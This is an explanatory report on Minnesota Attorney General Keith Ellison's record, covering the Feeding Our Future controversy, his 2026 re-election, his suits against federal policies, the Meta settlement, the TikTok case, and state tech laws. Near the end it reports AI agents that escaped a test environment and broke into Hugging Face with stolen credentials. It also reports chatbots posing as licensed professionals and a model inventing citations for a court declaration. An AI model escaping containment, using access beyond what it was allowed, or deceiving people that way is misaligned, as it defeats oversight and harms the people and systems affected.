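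The accusation against Ellison concerned Feeding Our Future, a nonprofit that sponsored sites serving free meals to children during the COVID-19 pandemic. Federal prosecutors say the organization and its partners took more than $250 million in federal money, largely by claiming for meals they never served. State education officials reported their suspicions to the FBI in the spring of 2021, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Pertinent Timeline*. On December 11, 2021, about a month before the first federal searches, Ellison met with business owners connected to the scheme, and someone there secretly recorded the conversation.

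The business owners accused state agencies of racism and of withholding their money. On the recording, Ellison says "I'm here to help" and, about the state officials, "Let's just go fight these people" (O’Neil, 2025, *Minnesota AG Said, ‘Let’s Just Go Fight’ State Officials*, in the conservative Daily Signal). *Keith Ellison wilts in the hot seat*, from the conservative think tank American Experiment, reports that he accepted $10,000 in campaign donations from people associated with Feeding Our Future nine days after the meeting.

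In April 2025, Ellison answered a state House committee's questions about the meeting, according to MPR News' *Lawmakers grill Ellison over 2021 meeting* (2025). He said he had agreed to it at the request of a member of the clergy. His office already had a file open on businesses that received the money, but he said he did not know about the specific fraud allegations at the time. He also said he had refused a contribution offered in exchange for help, and had done nothing for the group once he looked into its complaints. The recording does not show that he went on to do what he had offered.

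Ellison's siding with the group against state agencies is harder to defend, because the attorney general represents those agencies. Even Coolican (2026), whose Minnesota Reformer column *Attorney general race* argued against Schutz, called the meeting foolish and said Ellison had sounded oblivious.

Ellison's office told Coolican that since 2019 it had charged 377 people with defrauding Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, and had won 358 convictions. That record is substantial, at about one conviction every eight days, but it concerns a different program, and the number of convictions does not measure how much money was lost before anyone acted.

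Ellison's main attack was that Schutz would be a "rubber stamp" for President Donald Trump. Larry Jacobs, a political scientist at the University of Minnesota, said the result would depend on whether voters treated the race as a referendum on fraud or on Trump. In late September, MPR News' *Minnesota attorney general race is referendum on fraud, Trump* (2026) cited a poll that gave Schutz a slight lead. Outside groups had spent more than $12 million on the contest by mid-October, according to MPR News' *Ellison faces another tough test in closely watched attorney general's race* (2026).

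Ellison won on November 3 with about 54% of the vote, his best result in three races for the office. Democrats also won the governorship and both chambers of the Legislature that day, so his win is weak evidence that voters accepted his account of the fraud scandal. Trump's unpopularity probably helped him at least as much as that account did.

Ellison set out his plans for a third term in MPR News' *Attorney General Ellison talks about agenda after 'blue wave'* (2026). He blamed unchecked mergers for much of the country's inequality. The new Legislature could give his office stronger powers to investigate mergers. He also promised to work with Governor-elect Amy Klobuchar against fraud in public programs.

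### Suing the Trump administration

Ellison also intends to keep suing the federal government. By November 2026, he had filed more than 70 lawsuits against the second Trump administration's policies, according to CBS News' *Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison says, after midterm win, he'll keep battling* (2026). A spokesperson had put the number at 75 in September, or almost four a month. He filed many of the lawsuits with other Democratic attorneys general.

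Many of the suits are about money. When the federal health department tried to cut $275 million in public health grants to Minnesota, a final ruling could have come too late for the programs that depended on them. States therefore often ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks the government's action while the case continues. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, the state typically has to show that it is likely to win and that it will suffer irreparable harm without the order.

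In July 2026 Ellison joined a lawsuit challenging new conditions on disaster grants. The conditions would have required states to help enforce federal immigration law and let the Department of Homeland Security cancel any grant at any time. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) argued that the conditions violated the Constitution's limits on federal spending conditions and the law on how agencies make decisions. Ellison had already won two similar cases.

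Ellison told the Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder (2025) that the lawsuits had recovered more than $2 billion for the state. The figure is his own. The money was federal funding that the administration had withheld, so it is better understood as an avoided loss than as new income.

Other cases concern Operation Metro Surge, which sent large numbers of immigration agents to Minnesota in the winter of 2025–26. Federal officers killed two Minnesotans, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, in January. Ellison and the Hennepin County attorney sued for evidence about the killings that federal officials were withholding, and eventually obtained it. In late September state officials were still deciding whether to bring charges.

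Minnesota, Minneapolis and St. Paul had also sued over the operation itself, and the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss that case. Ellison argued that the harm was continuing even if the operation was over, and that the agents could return (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison defends Metro Surge lawsuit from DOJ's motion to dismiss*, 2026). His office cited a February interview in which Tom Homan, the White House's "border czar," said agents would come back if needed.

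Schutz called the immigration litigation a waste of taxpayers' money. Harry Niska, a Republican leader in the Minnesota House, was more moderate early in Trump's second term. In the Star Tribune's *AG Keith Ellison is leading the charge against Trump in Minnesota*, he accepted that an attorney general may sue when the federal government exceeds its authority, but doubted that it was doing so. Ilhan Omar, who succeeded Ellison in Congress, replied in effect that the country faced a constitutional crisis and needed serious litigation. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Minnesota Litigation Tracker* presents the suits as part of the office's ordinary work of protecting Minnesotans from those who harm them.

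In the Star Tribune's *As Minnesota AG fights Trump in court*, Ilan Wurman, a constitutional law professor at the University of Minnesota, raised the concern that states were suing more often and claiming an interest in disputes that would not normally involve them. Minnesota had joined 16 suits in the first ten weeks of Trump's term.

The grant cases easily meet state law's test of a direct interest, because the state itself loses the money. The Metro Surge case does too, since the state and its two largest cities say the operation harmed them directly. Wurman's concern applies more strongly to suits over national policies such as birthright citizenship, where the people most directly affected can sue for themselves.

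## How social media and AI became part of the office's work

Ellison's office first took on the technology industry through consumer protection law. In its lawsuits against Meta and TikTok, the office argues, as it had against JUUL, that each company built a product to hook minors and misled the public about the danger. Since 2023 the office has also written two reports on technology for the Legislature, defended new state laws against challenges from technology companies and pressed Congress to regulate AI.

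### The Meta lawsuit

Minnesota was one of many states in the Meta case and did not lead it. In May 2021 Ellison was one of 44 attorneys general who urged Facebook to abandon a planned version of Instagram for children under 13. That November he joined a national investigation of Instagram. The attorneys general concluded that Meta, which owns both services, had designed features to addict children, documented the resulting harm to their mental health internally, and failed to warn parents.

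In October 2023 Ellison and other attorneys general sued Meta in federal court in California. They alleged that Meta built addictive features, such as endless scrolling, to keep young people on its apps. They also accused Meta of falsely assuring parents that its services were safe and of collecting personal information from children under 13 without parental consent, which federal law forbids.

Meta failed to get key parts of the case dismissed in 2025 and failed to win it without a trial in June 2026. The trial opened in August. Lawyers from California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey presented the states' case and Minnesota supported them, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Three years after filing, bipartisan trial begins against Meta for addictive features* (2026). Minnesota had gone to trial alone in its earlier case against JUUL.

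The court had set aside six to eight weeks for the trial, but the parties settled on August 26, about a week in. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement the same day. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that she first pressed the lawyers on its details at a hearing. Forty-seven states, the District of Columbia and three territories joined the settlement, many more than had gone to trial. Meta denied liability. As with JUUL, the settlement came before any verdict on whether the design broke the law.

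Meta will pay the states between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, according to *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Minnesota's share is between $214 million and $307 million. The state will also receive $8.5 million to settle older claims that Facebook shared users' information with outside companies such as Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

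Other totals have circulated, and PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) explained most of the difference. The settlement's table of payments to each state adds up to about $16.7 billion. The table leaves out $75 million for the states' costs and $459 million for the Cambridge Analytica claims, and adding these brings the maximum to about $17.2 billion. Meta's figure of roughly $18 billion does not match the documents.

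Even the minimum is about three and a half times what Minnesota won from JUUL. But Meta will pay it over ten years, so the guaranteed amount averages about $21 million a year.

### What Meta has to change

The new rules apply to users aged 13 to 17 and limit their combined use of Instagram and Facebook to two hours a day. The apps must interrupt them after every 15 minutes of continuous use, with longer pauses at 60 and 90 minutes, and must block access between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta must also silence notifications during school hours, hide the number of "likes" by default and stop offering filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Teenagers can replace the algorithmic feed with one that shows only the accounts they follow, in chronological order.

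These measures fail if a 15-year-old can pass for an adult, so Meta must check ages by methods that meet set error limits. A commercial method, for instance, must not misclassify more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds as adults. An independent auditor will test whether the measures work.

Ellison's office calls the two-hour limit a "hard cap", which is too strong. A supervising parent can relax it. Messaging and videos of 22 minutes or more do not count towards it, so a teenager who has used up the two hours on short clips can keep watching long ones. The time limits also expire after five years.

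The rules would become stricter if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube all accepted comparable terms. Each Meta app would then be limited to an hour a day, the night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and both rules would last ten years. The states would also become eligible for about the last $5 billion if Meta's rivals also paid enough. Minnesota's share of that money would be $93 million.

Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, called this a bounty that a company pays state officials for imposing rules on its competitors, and found no precedent for it. Common rules make sense because a teenager locked out of Instagram can open TikTok, and Ellison said he expected the settlement "to set a template" for the industry. But he is also suing TikTok, and his state now stands to gain if TikTok accepts the same terms as Meta, even if other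 terms would protect children better.

Keller also objected on free speech grounds. She argued that the First Amendment prevents states from passing many of the laws they would like to apply to social media, and that a settlement lets them get similar results by private agreement. Teenagers, whose access to information is at stake, had no chance to contest it.

An earlier ruling in the same federal court gives this some support. In 2023, in lawsuits over young users' injuries, the court held that federal law shielded social media companies from liability for failing to block use at certain times of day. The settlement includes such a block, which Meta was free to accept. The states had won the right to try their design claims, but it is doubtful that they could have obtained every one of these changes from a judge.

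### The TikTok lawsuit

Ellison brought the TikTok case himself in a Minnesota court on August 19, 2025. According to the complaint, 517,303 Minnesota children were using the app in 2022, some as young as five.

The Hennepin County District Court's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* lists seven claims. In two of them, the state alleges that TikTok's addictive features, including its recommendation engine, infinite scroll and notifications, are unfair or unconscionable. One of these relies on the 2023 addition to the consumer fraud act, so the state can challenge the app's design without proving that TikTok lied about it. In two other claims, the state accuses the company of misleading the public about safety.

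The other three concern TikTok LIVE, the app's livestreaming service, and the virtual currency people spend there. The state says that TikTok knew adults were using the system to exploit children sexually and financially, that it took a commission on the transactions, and that it moved money without the license Minnesota requires.

TikTok asked the court to throw out the whole case, arguing that it offers the same app nationwide and had not aimed its business at Minnesota. Judge Rachna Sullivan disagreed because the company sells advertising directed at Minnesotans and had advertised its app to them on Facebook.

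The more important defense was Section 230, a federal law that does not treat a website as the publisher of what other people post on it. TikTok said that choosing which videos to show, and in what order, is what publishers do. Sullivan answered that the state blamed the alleged harm on features TikTok had designed itself, not on the content of any video. She considered an Oregon ruling of June 2025 TikTok's strongest support, but thought the judge there had read the case as an attack on the spread of other people's videos.

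That distinction is easy to accept for the virtual currency and TikTok's own statements about safety, but harder to accept for the recommendation engine. An endless feed would not addict viewers if the videos bored them, so the harm must depend partly on what the videos contain. The 2023 federal ruling in the injury lawsuits had treated both endless feeds and algorithms that promote addictive use as protected.

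Sullivan responded similarly to the First Amendment defense, in which TikTok compared its design choices to a newspaper editor's decisions about what to print. She held that TikTok's choices were conduct, not speech, and noted that the Supreme Court has not yet decided how the Constitution treats algorithms that only react to what a user does online. An appeals court could disagree with her.

TikTok also argued that the attorney general could not enforce the money-transmission law until the state's commerce commissioner referred the matter to him. Sullivan found no such requirement. That finding may help Ellison well beyond social media, since it confirms that he can act on unlawful business practices without waiting for another official.

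The March 2026 order lets the case continue but establishes nothing about what TikTok did, because a judge has to assume at this stage that the complaint is true. The next step was discovery, in which the state can demand the company's internal documents, according to *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

In September TikTok settled a similar lawsuit with Alabama, agreeing to pay $116.2 million immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general also settle. Keller judged TikTok's promises to change the app weak compared with Meta's. Minnesota is not part of that agreement, and Ellison has a financial reason to hold out for stricter terms, because terms as loose as Alabama's might not count as comparable to Meta's, and Minnesota would then lose its chance at the extra $93 million.

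### Two reports for the Legislature

In 2023 the Legislature directed the office to study how new technology affects young people. The first volume, published in February 2024, covered social media and artificial intelligence. It recommended curbs on manipulative design and more openness from companies about the experiments they run on their users. The second, published in February 2025, focused on how children and teenagers were using AI tools and the harm those tools were doing.

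The Legislature enacted part of this agenda. In 2024 it required social media platforms to disclose more about how they work, a milder measure than restricting their design. In 2025 it voted to require mental-health warnings on the platforms, and it has since banned nudification, the use of software to turn a real person's picture into a fake nude.

The reports gave legislators useful information, but they deserve some caution as evidence because the office was also an advocate. When the first volume came out, the office had been suing Meta for four months over the same kinds of features, so it had already taken a side on whether they were harmful.

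### Defending the new laws

The attorney general normally defends Minnesota's laws when someone challenges them in court, and is often the named defendant. Ellison has therefore been the defendant in several cases about technology and free speech.

The first concerned deepfakes, realistic fake recordings or images of real people. A 2023 law made it a crime to spread one without the person's consent in the period before an election, to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared one of them, sued in 2024. They argued that the law punished political speech and would frighten people out of making jokes. The state replied that the law covered only fakes convincing enough to deceive a reasonable person.

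To support the law, Ellison's office submitted a declaration on the danger of convincing fakes by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The declaration cited nonexistent articles, which GPT-4o, an AI model, had generated when Hancock used it to help with the drafting. Ellison's office said it had not known the citations were false and asked to file a corrected version. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused and excluded the declaration, adding that lawyers may now need to ask their witnesses whether they have used AI.

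Provinzino still declined to issue a preliminary injunction against the law. She reasoned that the law did not threaten Kohls because he labeled his videos as parody, and that Franson's 16-month wait to sue weakened her claim that she needed urgent relief. The 8th Circuit upheld the decision. Because these reasons concerned the two plaintiffs, the main free-speech question remained open.

X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, took up that question in its own lawsuit in April 2025. A platform has to judge quickly whether a clip is fake, whether it would fool anyone and what the poster intended. X argued that the threat of criminal punishment would push platforms to remove lawful political speech to be safe. That is a more serious problem than the one Kohls raised, because the cautious choice is nearly always to delete.

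NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, has challenged the warning-label law, arguing that it forces companies to speak. In its own case, TikTok also invoked the principle that the government may require a product warning only if it is purely factual and uncontroversial. A cigarette label easily passes that test. Whether a social media label does depends on its wording, because "some young people report harm" is much easier to establish than "this app damages your mental health."

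xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, went to court against the nudification ban. In September 2026 it was refused a preliminary injunction, which left the ban standing while the case continued. Computer-made images can be a form of expression, so the free-speech question is a real one. But a fake nude has an identifiable victim who never agreed to it, and the state does not need to settle any disputed science to show the harm. Of the three laws, this one looks the easiest to defend.

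### Asking Congress for AI rules

Federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, would put all of these state laws at risk. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, according to their national association (NAAG, 2025). They said that states had already passed targeted laws on issues such as scams and deepfakes, and needed to be able to respond to new problems.

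On September 24, 2026, Ellison joined 25 other attorneys general in a letter asking Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately. He compared AI to aircraft and aspirin, which the government already regulates for safety. "It is past time Congress do the same with artificial intelligence," he said in *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). He added that the technology "has the potential to cause big problems or to help solve them."

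The letter went well beyond consumer protection. Its starting point was an incident in July in which OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The attorneys general blamed the way companies train such systems, which rewards a model for reaching its goal and may teach it to do so by reckless means.

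They asked for federal oversight of safety testing, public investigations of incidents, and safety decisions by people who do not have to maximize profit, according to *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026). They wanted international cooperation to pace the technology and prevent harmful superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They also asked Congress to leave state laws in force and let state officials enforce the federal ones.

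That last demand matters most for Ellison's office because a federal law without it could improve safety testing and still override the state laws he defends. Companies have a fair complaint about having to follow fifty sets of rules, and Ellison had wanted one national rule when he campaigned in Congress against universal default. The letter's answer is to treat federal law as a minimum that states may exceed.

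The bipartisan coalition consisted of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa, making it much smaller than the one that settled with Meta. Regulating AI development has not yet drawn the near-unanimous support from the country's attorneys general that protecting children on Instagram did.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

In October 2026, the company behind Character.AI went bankrupt. Its users talk to chatbots that play characters, from cartoon figures to supposed therapists and doctors. Two days after the company announced its bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general, including Ellison, filed a notice with the court. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026), the chatbots had posed as licensed professionals, exposed young users to sexualized and violent conduct, and encouraged children to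 use illegal drugs.

A bankruptcy court usually tries to raise money for a company's creditors, and a buyer might pay for a store of intimate conversations. The attorneys general wanted any sale to include protections for children and consumers. In November, TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general had moved to block the sale of users' chats.

They seem to have got part of what they wanted. In early December the company announced that a bidder had won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. The company said the buyer would get adults' data but not the accounts or data of users under 18.
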